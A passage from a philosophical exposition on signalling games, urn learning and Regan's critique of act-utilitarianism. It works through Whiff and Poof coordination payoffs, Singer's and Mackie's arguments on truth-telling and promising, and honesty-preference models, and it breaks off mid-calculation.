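Suppose Ann and Ben are in this position. The north and south roads are equally likely to be open, and Ann can whistle or clap, neither of which means anything yet. She has two urns, one for days when the north road is open and one for days when the south road is, and each contains a ball marked "whistle" and a ball marked "clap". Ben has an urn for whistles and an urn for claps, each containing a ball marked "north" and a ball marked "south". Every morning goes as follows:

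1. Ann sees which road is open, draws a ball from the urn for that road, and makes the sound marked on it.
2. Ben draws a ball from the urn for the sound he has heard, and takes the road marked on it.
3. If the road is open, each puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind.
4. If the road is closed, each puts the ball back and adds nothing.

At first Ben finds the open road half the time. Suppose that on the first morning the north road is open, Ann whistles, and Ben goes north. Ann's urn for north days now has two whistle balls and one clap ball, and Ben's whistle urn has two north balls and one south ball. On the next day when the north road is open, he will find it with probability

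2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 61 per cent.

On a day when the south road is open, Ben's chance of finding it has fallen to 5/12, or about 42 per cent, because a whistle now tends to send him north. His average chance over both kinds of day is 37/72, slightly over a half. If he does find the south road, the probability that Ann clapped is three fifths, so success on those days will more often strengthen the link between clapping and south. The accident that linked whistling with north has therefore also made clapping more likely to become linked with south.

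Raffaele Argiento, Robin Pemantle, Skyrms and Stanislav Volkov proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that this process leads to perfect signalling with probability 1. In the long run the whistle comes to mean one road and the clap the other, and the two possible codes are equally likely to emerge. Simon Huttegger obtained a similar result for evolving populations in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (2007). He used the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies spread if they do better than the population average and decline if they do worse. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, the population reaches a perfect code from almost every starting point.

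These results disprove the idea that signalling can arise only where people already expect it. Success makes the learners more likely to repeat what they did, and that is enough for signalling to arise. They never form an expectation, and they do not have to recognise a success as the solution to a problem, though Piper thought they must.

The urns fix a short list of sounds in advance, which Piper could object to. But Skyrms also studied learners who begin with no signals. Each of the sender's urns starts with a single black ball, and drawing it means trying a new sound. If the receiver's guess succeeds, both add the sound to their repertoire. In his simulations these learners reached efficient codes, sometimes with several sounds for the same state, although the stock of possible sounds was unlimited.

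Strict act-utilitarians would always choose whatever looked best on their evidence instead of drawing balls from urns. They could learn faster after a lucky start. If the whistle worked on the first north day, Ann should whistle on the next one. On the first south day she should clap, because a whistle would probably send Ben north. Ben has never heard a clap and has to guess, but that evening he learns that the south road was open, which completes the code. An unlucky start can cause more trouble. If Ann whistles for north and Ben goes south, she may infer that whistles send him south, while he infers that a whistle means the north road is open. They may then miss each other again, because each is adjusting to what the other did the day before.

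### Where signalling gets stuck

The guarantee depends on the two states being equally likely. Suppose the north road is open on nine days out of ten and Ben always takes it. He is right 90 per cent of the time without listening to Ann. A clap should send him south only if

0.1 × *s* > 0.9 × *n*,

where *s* is the probability that Ann claps when the south road is open and *n* the probability that she claps when the north road is. Her clapping must therefore be more than nine times as likely on a south day as on a north day. If the roads were equally likely to be open, any difference between *s* and *n* would be enough. Weak tendencies that would have grown into a code in the equal case can die out here before Ben has any reason to attend to them. Huttegger showed that some evolving populations do then settle into ignoring the signals.

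With three states, learners can get stuck even if the states are equally likely. Suppose there is also an east road and a third sound, a stamp. Ann whistles when either the north or the south road is open, and on east days sometimes claps and sometimes stamps. Ben goes east when he hears a clap or a stamp, and chooses between north and south at random when he hears a whistle. He is always right on east days and right half the time on the others, so he finds the open road two thirds of the time. He would find it one third of the time by guessing at random, and every day with a perfect code.

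Ann and Ben have enough sounds for a perfect code, but they are using two of them for the same road. They could fix this by reserving the clap for north. If only Ann changes, Ben goes east whenever she claps for north, and his success rate on north days falls from one half to zero. If only Ben changes, he goes north on the east days when she claps. Neither can improve the result without the other, just as neither Whiff nor Poof can when both are leaving their buttons unpushed.

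In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006), Jeffrey Barrett measured how often urn learners fail to reach a perfect code. With equally likely states and as many signals as states, about 10 per cent of his runs failed with three states, 22 per cent with four and 59 per cent with eight. Evolving populations did better. Huttegger, Skyrms, Rory Smead and Kevin Zollman (2010) found that, with three states, just under 5 per cent of simulated starting populations ended in a partly informative code. Barrett and Zollman reported in 2009 that learners who gradually forget old results escape from partly informative codes more often, because their early successes have less influence on which signals they use later.

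## Singer's and Mackie's reply that a slight tendency towards truth is enough

Lewis's act-utilitarians use what they remember of each other, and Skyrms's urn learners repeat whatever has worked before. In "Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?" (1972), Peter Singer tried to answer Hodgson without relying on either. He argued that a hearer with no evidence about a speaker would still be slightly more inclined to believe her than to disbelieve her. That small inclination would give the speaker a reason to tell the truth, which would give the hearer a much better reason to believe her. J. L. Mackie made a similar argument in "The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism" (1973).

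### One true answer and many false ones

Singer first claims that perfect act-utilitarians would hardly ever have a reason to lie. The compliment about the hat is an exception, and Pruss (2019) thinks such exceptions are harmful. If Ann's friends know that she would praise bad work whenever praise would cheer them up, they will discount her praise of good work too. Praise from someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself would please them more. Ann shares her friends' goal, their happiness, but cannot give them this extra pleasure. The problem arises because it is pleasant in itself to believe praise, whether or not the praise is true. It doesn't arise when she tells Ben which road is open, since his belief matters only because it affects where he goes.

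Singer's second argument, as the lecture notes in *Summary* present it, is that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so a speaker who wants the hearer to do the best thing should tell the truth even if he is only 50 per cent likely to believe her. In his example, there are ten buses at a station and only one goes to Ben's town. If Ann names the right bus, Ben has a 1/2 chance of getting home. If she names a wrong one, he gets home only if he disbelieves her and then picks the right bus from the other nine, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/9, or about 6 per cent.

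One objection in the notes is that some questions, such as whether there is a late train on Monday evenings, have only two answers. If Ben disbelieves the false answer, he arrives at the true one, so lying works as well as telling the truth. Singer suggests rephrasing the question to allow more answers. According to the notes, one could add options about whether the moon is made of cheese, but Ann and Ben would both disregard them.

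The bus example has a further weakness. Let *b* be the probability that Ben takes the bus Ann names, and suppose that he otherwise picks at random from the remaining *n* − 1. Telling the truth gets him home with probability *b*, and lying with probability (1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1). Telling the truth is better when

*b* > 1/*n*.

If Ben ignored Ann and chose one of the *n* buses at random, he would take the one she named with probability 1/*n*, and what she said would make no difference. With ten buses, that is one chance in ten. Singer's even chance is five times as high, so Singer has already assumed that Ben is listening to Ann and is fairly inclined to trust her.

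### How a small tilt could grow

Singer also argues that belief is slightly more likely than disbelief. Suppose someone recommends a film to him without being asked. On Hodgson's view, the speaker might be naming a bad film in the hope that Singer will disbelieve him. Singer asks why the speaker would have bothered to speak if he thought belief and disbelief equally likely. He adds that taking the remark as true is a little easier than taking it as false, and that the speaker knows this too.

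A small difference would be enough in the original game, where each of the two roads is equally likely to be open. If Ann thinks Ben is 51 per cent likely to take the road she names and 49 per cent likely to take the other, she should name the open road every time, not just 51 per cent of the time. If Ben can work this out, he should take the road she names every time, so their trust is complete after two steps of reasoning.

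Regan replies in *The Inadequacy of Act-Utilitarianism*, the second chapter of his book, that the easiest thing of all is to ignore the remark. If Ben ignores it, he is no more likely to follow Ann's words than to go against them, so their reasoning has no difference to amplify. Piper, in a footnote to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, likewise accuses Singer of assuming the good effects of truth-telling that he needs to explain.

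Regan's objection requires the two probabilities to be exactly equal from Ann's point of view. This is plausible if Ben has never heard a word before, because he could not go against a sound that means nothing to him. It is much less plausible if Ann and Ben are adults who have been talking all their lives. Ann would then need only to suspect that Ben might be listening and to think that listeners follow directions more often than they reverse them.

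### "Go to your left!"

Mackie imagines that he is about to walk into someone on the pavement. They will pass safely if both step to their own left or both step to their own right, and neither cares which. Mackie calls, "Go to your left!" The other person speaks English and knows that Mackie wants only to get past, so he steps to his left, and so does Mackie. According to Mackie, the hearer has no other way to explain why someone with that aim would shout.

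Regan admits that he would step to his left if Mackie shouted this at him, but only because people already communicate by speaking. In a world without speech, even if a hearer guessed that the shout had some purpose, "left" would mean nothing to him, and he would be as likely to step to one side as the other, just as if Mackie had kept quiet. Pointing would work better. Mackie's example therefore shows that English speakers could go on using English after becoming act-utilitarians, but not how people without a language could acquire one.

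### When the hearer already has a good guess

Even when people listen, a slight tendency towards truth may have no effect if one road is usually open. The urn learners faced the same problem. Suppose the north road is open on 70 per cent of days and the south road on the rest. Each day Ann says "north" or "south", and whichever road is open, her report is correct with probability *q*. Ben will be right with probability *q* if he follows her reports and 0.7 if he always goes north, so he should follow them only if *q* is above 0.7.

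The same threshold follows from what he should believe when she says "south". The probability that the south road is open is then

0.3*q* / (0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*)),

which is above one half only if *q* > 0.7. If Ann is right 51 per cent of the time, hearing "south" raises the probability from 30 per cent to about 31 per cent, and Ben should still go north. Since he would also go north if she said "north", her reports never change what he does. She then has no practical reason to make them more accurate, and they could stay at 51 per cent indefinitely.

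Singer could reply that a rational speaker would not be right only 51 per cent of the time. If Ann thinks Ben is even slightly more likely to follow her words than to go against them, she should always tell the truth, however often the north road is open. This is correct, but Ben has to know that she thinks so. Suppose he gives probability *t* to her deliberately telling the truth, and otherwise expects her words to be random. Her reports are then correct with probability

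*t* + (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*)/2,

which exceeds 0.7 only if *t* is above 0.4. So a slight tilt in what Ann expects of Ben is enough to make her truthful, but Ben needs to be more than 40 per cent confident that she is trying to inform him. If the north road were open on 90 per cent of days, he would need to be more than 80 per cent confident.

### An agreement between Whiff and Poof

Regan treats agreements the same way as statements. Suppose Whiff and Poof can talk before they act. They agree to push, and each then sits alone in front of his button. The agreement changes how the acts are described but leaves the values the same.

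| | Poof keeps the agreement | Poof breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff keeps the agreement** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff breaks it** | 0 | 6 |

Act-utilitarianism still requires each agent to do whatever the other does, so it is an equilibrium for both to keep the agreement, and also for both to break it.

The obvious reply is that the agreement makes each more likely to push. If it makes Poof likely enough to push, Whiff ought to push as well. Regan accepts this conditional but says nobody has yet given a reason to think the agreement changes what either expects. One might answer that an exchange of words isn't an agreement unless it changes someone's expectations. Regan doesn't mind defining agreements this way, but then Whiff and Poof may be unable to make one, however many words they exchange.

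A small change in expectations would not always help either. Whiff's threshold for pushing is still 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. If their conversation raises his estimate that Poof will push from 35 to 40 per cent, he should now push. If it raises his estimate from 10 to 30 per cent, pushing has an expected value of 3 and not pushing has an expected value of 4.2, so he should still break the agreement. If Poof can predict this, his own estimate that Whiff will push should fall to zero, and the reasoning that was supposed to amplify a slight tendency to keep agreements eliminates it instead.

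Making an agreement can also take time and effort. Regan notes that where there is little to gain from coordinating, act-utilitarianism may even forbid people to make one.

Regan nevertheless thinks that Singer and Mackie refute Hodgson, who held that act-utilitarians could not possibly use agreements. Regan claims only that the fact that people are act-utilitarians does not guarantee that their words will affect what anyone expects or does. He objects to Singer and Mackie only insofar as they meant that act-utilitarians could certainly use agreements.

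### Whether a practice could build up

A defender of act-utilitarianism can also appeal to the teaching effect that Gibbard described. Perhaps Whiff should keep his word even if Poof breaks his, losing 6 units now to strengthen the general expectation that people keep agreements.

Regan answers that one person can hardly change this expectation where most people ignore agreements. Suppose, for example, that a thousand people regularly face Whiff and Poof's problem with strangers, and that each estimates the chance of a stranger keeping an agreement by the share of people who do. The estimate has to pass 3/8, so at least 376 people must keep their agreements before it is best for the others to do so. If only fifty keep theirs, one more raises the estimate from 5 per cent to 5.1 per cent, which gives nobody a reason to act differently, and the extra person loses 6 units whenever she pushes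 alone. But if nine hundred people keep their agreements, the others have an excellent reason to join them.

Each of the 950 people who ignore their agreements faces the same situation and could only make things worse by changing alone, so it is hard to blame them. Starting the practice is therefore another version of Whiff and Poof's problem, with hundreds of people instead of two.

Singer's view that people should count their share of what a group achieves does not help here, even if we accept it. If 376 people started the practice together, each could claim part of the credit, but Regan points out that someone who tries alone and fails has produced no benefit to share in. He also does not expect her example to inspire others. He thinks other act-utilitarians would treat her act as an aberration if act-utilitarianism would not justify it apart from its influence as an example.

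That last reply is less convincing when the same two people deal with each other often. Suppose Whiff has broken ten agreements with Poof and now begins to keep every one. Poof estimates Whiff's reliability by the rule used earlier for Lewis's messages, which gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* kept agreements out of *n*. This is 6/17 (about 35 per cent) after five kept agreements and 7/18 (about 39 per cent) after six, when Poof should begin to push. By then Whiff has lost 6 units six times, 36 in all. Every later agreement is worth 10 instead of 6, so he recovers the loss after nine more. He should therefore start keeping his agreements if the two are going to make more than fifteen.

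At least among people who meet often, this supports Hoerster's suggestion that we consider the effect of keeping all one's agreements. According to Regan, Hoerster accepted that limit, so act-utilitarians could all be reliable among friends and unreliable with everyone else without any of them doing wrong.

The calculation also depends on what Whiff does later, since keeping three agreements and then giving up would lose 18 units and gain nothing. Hoerster answers that the later acts are still Whiff's, so we should judge the whole series together. Regan thinks this begs the question, because Whiff cannot make next month's decision today.

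Narveson emphasises that promises have value before anyone keeps them. In a passage that Liberman quotes, Narveson says that the hearer can look forward to the promised act and adjust other plans to fit it. Suppose this adds 2 units to the outcome in which both push, making it worth 12. Whiff should then push if 12*p* > 6(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above one third. The benefit lowers the threshold a little, but Whiff still needs a reason to think that *p* is above it.

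Singer thinks it would be enough if people habitually told the truth and kept promises unless doing otherwise was clearly better, counting both the expectations they had raised and the value of the practice. According to the lecture notes in *Summary*, the value of the practice probably adds little to the case for keeping a promise, because one broken promise does little harm to a practice that thousands of people follow. And if everyone already understands that people break promises when this is best overall, breaking one for that reason gives nobody a new reason for distrust.

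A defender of act-utilitarianism could reply that in practice people generally keep their agreements, so assuming that they will does no harm. Regan agrees that people generally do, but he wants a theory that does not have to treat this as luck.

### Promises as forecasts

Singer proposes treating a promise as a kind of true statement. A driver who promises to take someone to the airport is sincerely saying that he strongly expects to do so because he intends to. According to the lecture notes in *Summary*, this amounts to saying that he will come unless coming turns out to be worse overall, counting any harm to the passenger if he doesn't show up. Singer thinks that if the passenger can believe him, she gets everything useful a promise could give her.

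Mueller (2003), in *Can They Say What They Want?*, denies that a perfect utilitarian, who knows everything and always does what is best, could make a genuine promise. She will do the promised act only if it is best, whether or not she has said "I promise". He therefore compares her words to condolences, which people offer for their effect on the listener. But the words can change which act is best. If the passenger believes the driver and makes no other arrangements, she will miss her flight unless he comes. If he had said nothing, she would have called a taxi.

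A promise and a forecast differ in what the driver must do when he learns something new. Suppose he says on Monday that he will come on Friday, and on Thursday he discovers that he could do more good elsewhere. His forecast was sincere, so he has done everything a forecaster should if he tells the passenger in time. If he had made an ordinary promise, he would also need her to release him, or a serious enough reason to break it, and a slightly better use of the afternoon would not be one.

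A passenger who shares his goal would not want to hold him to the drive if he came across someone who needed to get to hospital, because she would rather he did what was best. But she has to make her plans before she knows what he will learn, and he may have to act without knowing what she has planned.

Suppose that missing the flight would cost 100 units and that reserving a taxi costs 10, which she cannot get back. There is one chance in five that the driver will find something else to do that is worth 30 units, and he will find out too late to tell her. Two patterns are then stable:

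- If the passenger relies on the driver and he knows it, he will come whatever he learns, because the other activity is worth 30 and her flight is worth 100. She therefore has no reason to reserve a taxi.
- If she reserves a taxi and he knows it, he will do the other thing when the chance arises. If she gave up the taxi while he still thought she had one, she would have one chance in five of losing 100, an expected loss of 20. She should therefore pay the 10 and keep it.

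The second pattern loses 10 units on the taxi and gains 6 on average from the other activity, so it is 4 units worse than the first. But "I will come unless something better turns up" is true in both. What counts as better depends on whether she has a taxi, and whether she needs one depends on what he will count as better. An ordinary promise would give him a reason to come whether or not she had a taxi, so she could safely do without one. Singer's forecast gives him no such reason, so they need other grounds for expecting the first pattern.

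### A very small preference for honesty

Act-utilitarians might avoid some of these difficulties if they disliked lying, even very slightly. Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning and Games*, studied the weakest preference of this kind, in which honesty matters to players only when two actions give exactly the same ordinary payoff. Economists call this preference lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

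In the model, two players send each other messages at the same time, read them, and then act. The messages have fixed meanings in a language both players share. Each act has a message that commits the sender to exactly that act, and a further message commits the sender to nothing. Demichelis and Weibull proved that in a symmetric coordination game with a single best equilibrium, the best outcome is the only evolutionarily stable one. Roughly, this means that once a population has reached it, small groups who try something else do not spread.

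Whiff and Poof's game is of this type. Imagine a large population in which people meet in pairs to play it, and in which everyone ignores messages and leaves the buttons alone:

1. Some people say "I will push" and then do not push. Since nobody is listening, they could say "I promise nothing" and get the same payoff without lying. Their slight preference for honesty makes them switch.
2. Nobody now says "I will push", so it makes no difference how people would respond if someone did. Any tendency to respond in a way that harms the speaker can disappear by chance.
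3. A few people begin to say "I will push" and to push whenever they hear it in return. They still get 6 with everyone else, but they get 10 with each other.
4. Because they do better on average, their behaviour spreads.

The preference does not immediately remove the bad equilibrium. If everyone promises nothing and nobody pushes, no individual can do better alone, and nobody is lying. Some equilibria even involve dishonesty. Demichelis and Weibull describe two friends who jokingly tell each other to meet at the bad restaurant, each understanding that the other will go to the good one. If one left out the joke, the other would be confused and go to the bad restaurant. The gradual process of change favours the best outcome, but individual reasoning might not.

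In *Language, Meaning, and Games*, a comment on their paper, Heller (2014) argues that the result comes from treating honesty strictly as a tie-breaker. He notes that earlier work had already shown that, with only two acts and plenty of messages, only nearly efficient outcomes are stable, even without a preference for honesty. In his own example, which has three acts, each player gets 3 if both choose *a*, 2 if both choose *b*, 1 if both choose *c*, and nothing if they choose differently.

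Suppose there are four messages, "I will do *a*", "I will do *b*", "I will do *c*" and "I promise nothing". Everyone picks one at random, plays *c* if the two messages are the same, and plays *b* if they differ. The average payoff is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75,

although 3 is possible. This strange pattern is stable if nobody cares about honesty. People are already using all four messages, so no unused one is available for a small group to recognise each other by. A group that favoured one message would more often meet people who had sent the same one, and would get 1 instead of 2.

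With honesty as a tie-breaker, the pattern collapses. Nobody ever does *a*, so "I will do *a*" is always a lie, and everyone stops saying it. People who want to coordinate on *a* can then use that message. Suppose instead that lying lowers a person's payoff by 0.02 units. People can then send "I will do *a*" about 24 per cent of the time and "I promise nothing" about 26 per cent of the time. Senders of the rarer message are less likely to have a partner who sends the same one, so they get about 1.76 before the deduction for lying and 1.74 after it, which is about what senders of the other message get. Nobody gains by giving up the lie, so the inefficient pattern stays stable. Heller showed that this remains true however small the deduction is, as long as people weigh it against the other payoffs.

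He adds that even the original result does not require honesty. If one message were slightly harder to pronounce, and people used ease of pronunciation only to break ties, they would stop using that message, and it would become available in the same way.

A preference for honesty that only breaks ties is compatible with act-utilitarianism. When two acts tie for the best consequences, the theory permits either, so an agent who always chooses the honest one does nothing wrong. Regan sees insight in the general idea of adding principles that guide people towards the better equilibrium without requiring any act that the theory forbids, but he denies that adding more principles of the traditional utilitarian kind could make the theory adequate. An agent who would give up 0.02 units of good to avoid lying is not a strict act-utilitarian, unless lying makes her uncomfortable, since act-utilitarianism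 counts discomfort as a consequence. But she would then be weighing her discomfort against other goods, as the players in Heller's example do, and inefficient patterns could survive.

The tie-breaking preference would also help Ann and Ben if they already speak the same language. While Ben ignores Ann, what she says makes no difference to the outcome, so this preference alone is enough to make her name the open road. If Ben knows that she has the preference and that she thinks he is ignoring her, he should start listening, even if he has no initial tilt towards believing her. But he cannot infer the preference from her act-utilitarianism, because another act-utilitarian might break ties by tossing a coin.

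## Why act-utilitarianism permits the worse of two stable outcomes

A preference for honesty, a memory of past calls and a habit of keeping one's word are all additions to act-utilitarianism (AU). Donald Regan asked what AU guarantees without them if everyone satisfies it perfectly.

Regan thinks that utilitarians want a moral theory to be good for each person to follow alone and also good for everyone to follow together. He turns these wishes into two properties that a theory may or may not have:

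- **PropAU:** any individual who satisfies the theory does the best that individual can in the circumstances.
- **PropCOP:** if everyone satisfies the theory, the group produces the best results it can.

AU has PropAU by definition, because it requires each agent to do whatever has the best consequences given what everyone else does. It lacks PropCOP, because a group can fall short of its best possible outcome even when each member does the best they can given what the others do. In the Whiff and Poof example, the outcome is worth 6 when neither pushes their button, and neither can improve on it alone. Both have therefore satisfied AU, although together they could have produced 10.

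Both also satisfy AU if both push. Regan calls a theory "indeterminate" when everyone can satisfy it through several patterns of behaviour that differ in value. An indeterminate theory cannot have PropCOP, because at least one of those patterns must be worse than another. This problem differs from the old complaint that AU is hard to apply, because nobody in the example has misjudged anything or failed to do what the theory requires.

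The same thing can happen to a whole city. Sachs (2004), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Self-Defeating?*, imagines a flood that will destroy a city unless enough residents lay sandbags. Anyone who stays at home can earn money for charity. Suppose there are 1,000 residents, 600 are enough to hold back the water, saving the city is worth 10,000 units, and each resident who stays at home can earn 1 unit.

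| What the residents do | Total value | Does everyone satisfy AU? |
|---|---|---|
| All stay at home | 1,000 | Yes, because one person's sandbags would not save the city |
| All lay sandbags | 10,000 | No, because any one of them could go home and add 1 unit |
| 600 lay sandbags and 400 stay at home | 10,400 | Yes |

As Sachs points out, the results can be better when everyone violates AU than when everyone satisfies it. He also argues that act-utilitarians would in fact stay at home, because each has only a tiny chance of changing the outcome. This second argument is less convincing, since an act-utilitarian multiplies that chance by what is at stake. If a resident thinks every number of other volunteers from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the chance that exactly 599 will volunteer is one in a thousand. Her sandbags then have an expected value of 10 units, against 1 unit for staying at home.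 She should stay at home only if she puts that chance below one in ten thousand, for example because she expects almost no one else to volunteer, or far more people than are needed.

### Why the best pattern needs no self-restraint

AU does not prevent a group from doing its best. Regan proves that when a group produces the best results it can, every member satisfies AU. Suppose one member, Smith, did not. Then Smith could do something with better consequences, counting any changes it would cause in what the others do. The group could therefore have produced better results, which contradicts the assumption that it was doing its best.

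The best outcome therefore requires everyone to satisfy AU, but that is not enough to guarantee it. The proof depends on judging each act by the difference it makes, and it would fail if agents instead counted their share of the credit, as Singer proposed. In the project that needs sixty participants out of a hundred and is worth 110 units, the total is highest, at 150, when sixty people join and the other forty produce 1 unit each alone. If one of the forty joined as well, his share of the credit would be 110/61, or about 1.8 units. That is more than the 1 unit he produces alone, so he would join if he counted shares, and the total would fall to 149.

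Many critics have thought that act-utilitarianism gives people a reason to depart from the best pattern, just as self-interest gives Bill and Rose a reason not to swap caps. Their usual example is a lawn that people are tempted to walk across. In Regan's two-person version, the undamaged lawn is worth 10 units. The first crossing does 3 units of damage, and the second destroys the remaining 7. Each crossing saves the walker 4 units of trouble.

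| | Charlotte goes round | Charlotte crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Emily goes round** | 10 | 11 |
| **Emily crosses** | 11 | 8 |

AU requires Charlotte to cross only if Emily goes round. When both cross, either could raise the value from 8 to 11 by going round, so neither is satisfying AU. This answers the critics, who reason that AU requires each woman to cross if nobody is crossing, and that if both comply, they cross together and get 8 instead of the 10 they would have had by staying off the grass.

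Regan also gives a general proof that act-utilitarians with the same view of the good cannot be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In such a dilemma, each agent has an act that is best whatever the others do, yet everyone would prefer the result of some other pattern of acts. If the agents switch one at a time from that other pattern to their best acts, no switch can make the outcome worse. The final pattern is therefore at least as good as the one everyone was supposed to prefer, which contradicts the description of the dilemma.

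Everyone in a group can satisfy act-utilitarianism and still produce the worse of two stable outcomes. Suppose that ten people pass a lawn worth 50 units. Each crossing saves 1 unit, and each of the first five does 10 units of damage, after which further crossings do no damage. If nobody crosses, the total value is 50, and one person crossing would reduce it to 41. If all ten cross, the total is 10, and one person walking around would reduce it to 9. Everyone satisfies act-utilitarianism in both cases because nobody can improve the total by acting differently alone. Regan believes that paying taxes, voting and saving scarce resources often have this structure. People who share a goal are not tempted to leave the best pattern once they are in it, but they may have no way of reaching it from a worse one.

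### The appeal to what is obvious

Most people who look at Whiff and Poof's table feel that AU must somehow direct both of them to push. Regan examines several attempts to show that it does. The simplest is to say that pushing is obviously the thing to do. Mackie came close to this when he argued that rational, well-meaning agents who know the consequences of their acts, and know this about each other, will behave "as if their choices were concerted".

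Regan replies that Mackie never mentions the act-utilitarian principle (AU) in his argument. It may well be obvious that both should push, but AU doesn't make it obvious, since both also satisfy AU if neither pushes. If Poof fails to see this and doesn't push, the objective form of AU requires Whiff not to push either, however reasonable it was to expect Poof to push.

The subjective form gives Mackie's argument more force. If Whiff has good evidence that people like Poof find it obvious that they should push, he should put the probability that Poof will push above 3/8, and so push himself. Such evidence is easy to find in ordinary life, but it is evidence about how Poof thinks, and it would be just as useful to Whiff if Poof had never heard of utilitarianism. Regan, who was an act-utilitarian when he began his study, suspects that defenders of the theory assume act-utilitarians can do whatever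 people with common sense can do.

### Treating the other agent's acts as equally likely

If Whiff and Poof each treat the other as equally likely to push or not, both will push. Besides objecting that nothing in the case makes these odds correct, Regan shows that the success of the method is an accident of the numbers. He changes the value of one of the two mismatches, so that the outcome is worth 5 if only Whiff pushes:

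| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 5 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If each thinks the other is equally likely to push or not, pushing is worth (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 to Whiff and not pushing is worth (0 + 6)/2 = 3, so he pushes. For Poof, pushing is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and not pushing is worth (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, so he does not push. The outcome is worth 5, less than either stable pattern would give them.

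Reasoning further about each other does not help them. Suppose each works out what the other would do if he thought his partner equally likely to push or not, and responds to that. Whiff expects Poof not to push, so he holds back, expecting 6 rather than 5. Poof expects Whiff to push, so he pushes, expecting 10 rather than 5. As a result, only Poof pushes, and the outcome is worth 0. If each goes one step further and responds to this behaviour, they are back at 5. As long as both take the same number of steps, the outcome alternates between 5 and 0 and never reaches 6 or 10.

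### "If I push, he will push too"

Another argument relies on each agent knowing that the other is an act-utilitarian. Whiff reasons that if he pushes, pushing will be the right act for Poof, so Poof will push. If he does not push, Poof will not push either. Whiff concludes that he is choosing between 10 and 6, so he should push. Poof can reason the same way.

This would be a good argument if Poof could see Whiff's button before making his own choice. But they choose separately, and neither can influence the other. According to Regan, Whiff has confused two claims about Poof:

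- Poof satisfies AU in the situation that actually arises.
- Poof would satisfy AU whatever Whiff did.

The first claim is true when neither pushes, even if Poof would have left his button alone whatever Whiff did. In that case, Whiff could only do harm by pushing. Whiff's argument depends on the second claim, which describes what Regan calls a "perfect act-utilitarian".

Regan has two objections to filling the world with perfect act-utilitarians. The first is that no human being is guaranteed to do the right thing in every possible situation, including those he cannot observe. The second is that if Whiff and Poof were both perfect, each one's single choice would have to settle the other's, so each choice would seem to cause the other. Regan doubts that it would help to suppose that some earlier event settles both choices, because it is then unclear what it means to say that Poof would have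 responded correctly whatever Whiff did. He compares the difficulty with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice, and admits that he does not know how to resolve it.

Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality" relies on shared reasoning instead of causation. If a problem has a rational answer, that answer is the same for everyone in the same position, so each may consider only the cases in which all act alike. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, discusses this idea and a related one, choosing whatever act would be best if everybody did it. He reports Jon Elster's objection that the second idea is magical thinking, in which people act as if they could control what is outside their control. Istrate answers that such reasoning is worth studying because people do reason this way. His answer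 is fair as a description of people, but it gives Whiff no reason to push unless he knows that Poof reasons this way.

*Rationality and knowledge in game theory* identifies a similar mistake in arguments about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some writers have said that since the outcome will be symmetrical, a player who cooperates can count on her opponent to cooperate too. This treats a conclusion about how the game will turn out as an assumption about how one player responds to the other. Whiff makes the same mistake if he argues that because he and Poof will end up making the same choice, Poof will match whatever he chooses.

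### An example that might start an uprising

Gerald Barnes described a case with many more people. In Regan's version, a dictator rules a society of 1,000. If at least 500 people rise up at once, they will overthrow him, which would be very good. If fewer do, he will execute them and nothing else will change. The secret police will catch anyone who tries to organise a revolt beforehand. Barnes observed that if everyone stays at home, everyone satisfies AU, since nobody can overthrow the dictator alone.

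Narveson replied that someone should start things off by running through the streets with a gun. Others would see this and join in, and their example would bring out more. Regan answers by asking what the onlookers would have to believe:

1. If they are selfish and afraid, nobody will follow, so they must want to satisfy AU.
2. If each thinks that the others are selfish, each will expect the revolt to fail and stay indoors, so they must know that the others want to satisfy AU.
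3. If they wrongly think that even a successful revolt would do more harm than good, they will not join, so they must know the consequences.
4. They must also know that the others know the consequences, that the others know this about them, and so on.

Even with all of this, one person in the street does not make the right act any clearer to each onlooker unless it leads him to expect about 498 others to come out as well. If people would come out after a single example, Regan sees no reason why they would not have come out without one. He suspects that Narveson really thinks it obvious that they would, in which case Narveson's argument is the same as Mackie's.

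A cleverer version of the argument works backwards. If 499 people have risen, AU requires one more to join them. So if 498 have risen, AU requires another to join, because his joining will bring out the last one. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that AU requires the first person to rise. The argument would be sound if people came out one at a time in full view of each other and could rely on those after them to respond correctly. But in Barnes's case they have to act together, so there is no sequence to work back through, and nobody can wait to see what the other 499 have done. The argument also repeats the assumption that everyone is a perfect act-utilitarian.

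Narveson's advice is more reasonable for someone who is unsure what will happen. Suppose that overthrowing the dictator is worth 2,000 units and each execution costs 10. If nobody else would come out unless the revolt succeeded, a lone rebel should try when

2,000*q* > 10(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the probability that his example brings out enough others. He needs a chance of only about half of one per cent. But if a failed attempt would also draw fifty followers to their deaths, failure would cost 510 units and he would need a chance of about 20 per cent. Whether he has such a chance depends on how these particular people react to examples, and their being act-utilitarians does not settle that.

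### When acting alike is a mistake

Whiff and Poof are in exactly the same position, so it is tempting to think that AU must require the same act of both. Since the best thing they can do alike is push, AU would then require both to push. Regan tests this argument on another table:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 3 | 4 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 4 | 0 |

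Here, too, if both agents act alike, the best they can do is push, which is worth 3. But then neither satisfies AU, because either could raise the value to 4 by holding back. If each makes a definite choice, they both satisfy AU only when exactly one of them pushes. AU therefore requires two agents in identical positions to act differently, and it does not determine which of them should push.

They can do slightly better than 3 while still following the same policy. Suppose that each pushes with probability *p*, using a private randomising device. Both push with probability *p*², and exactly one pushes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the expected value is

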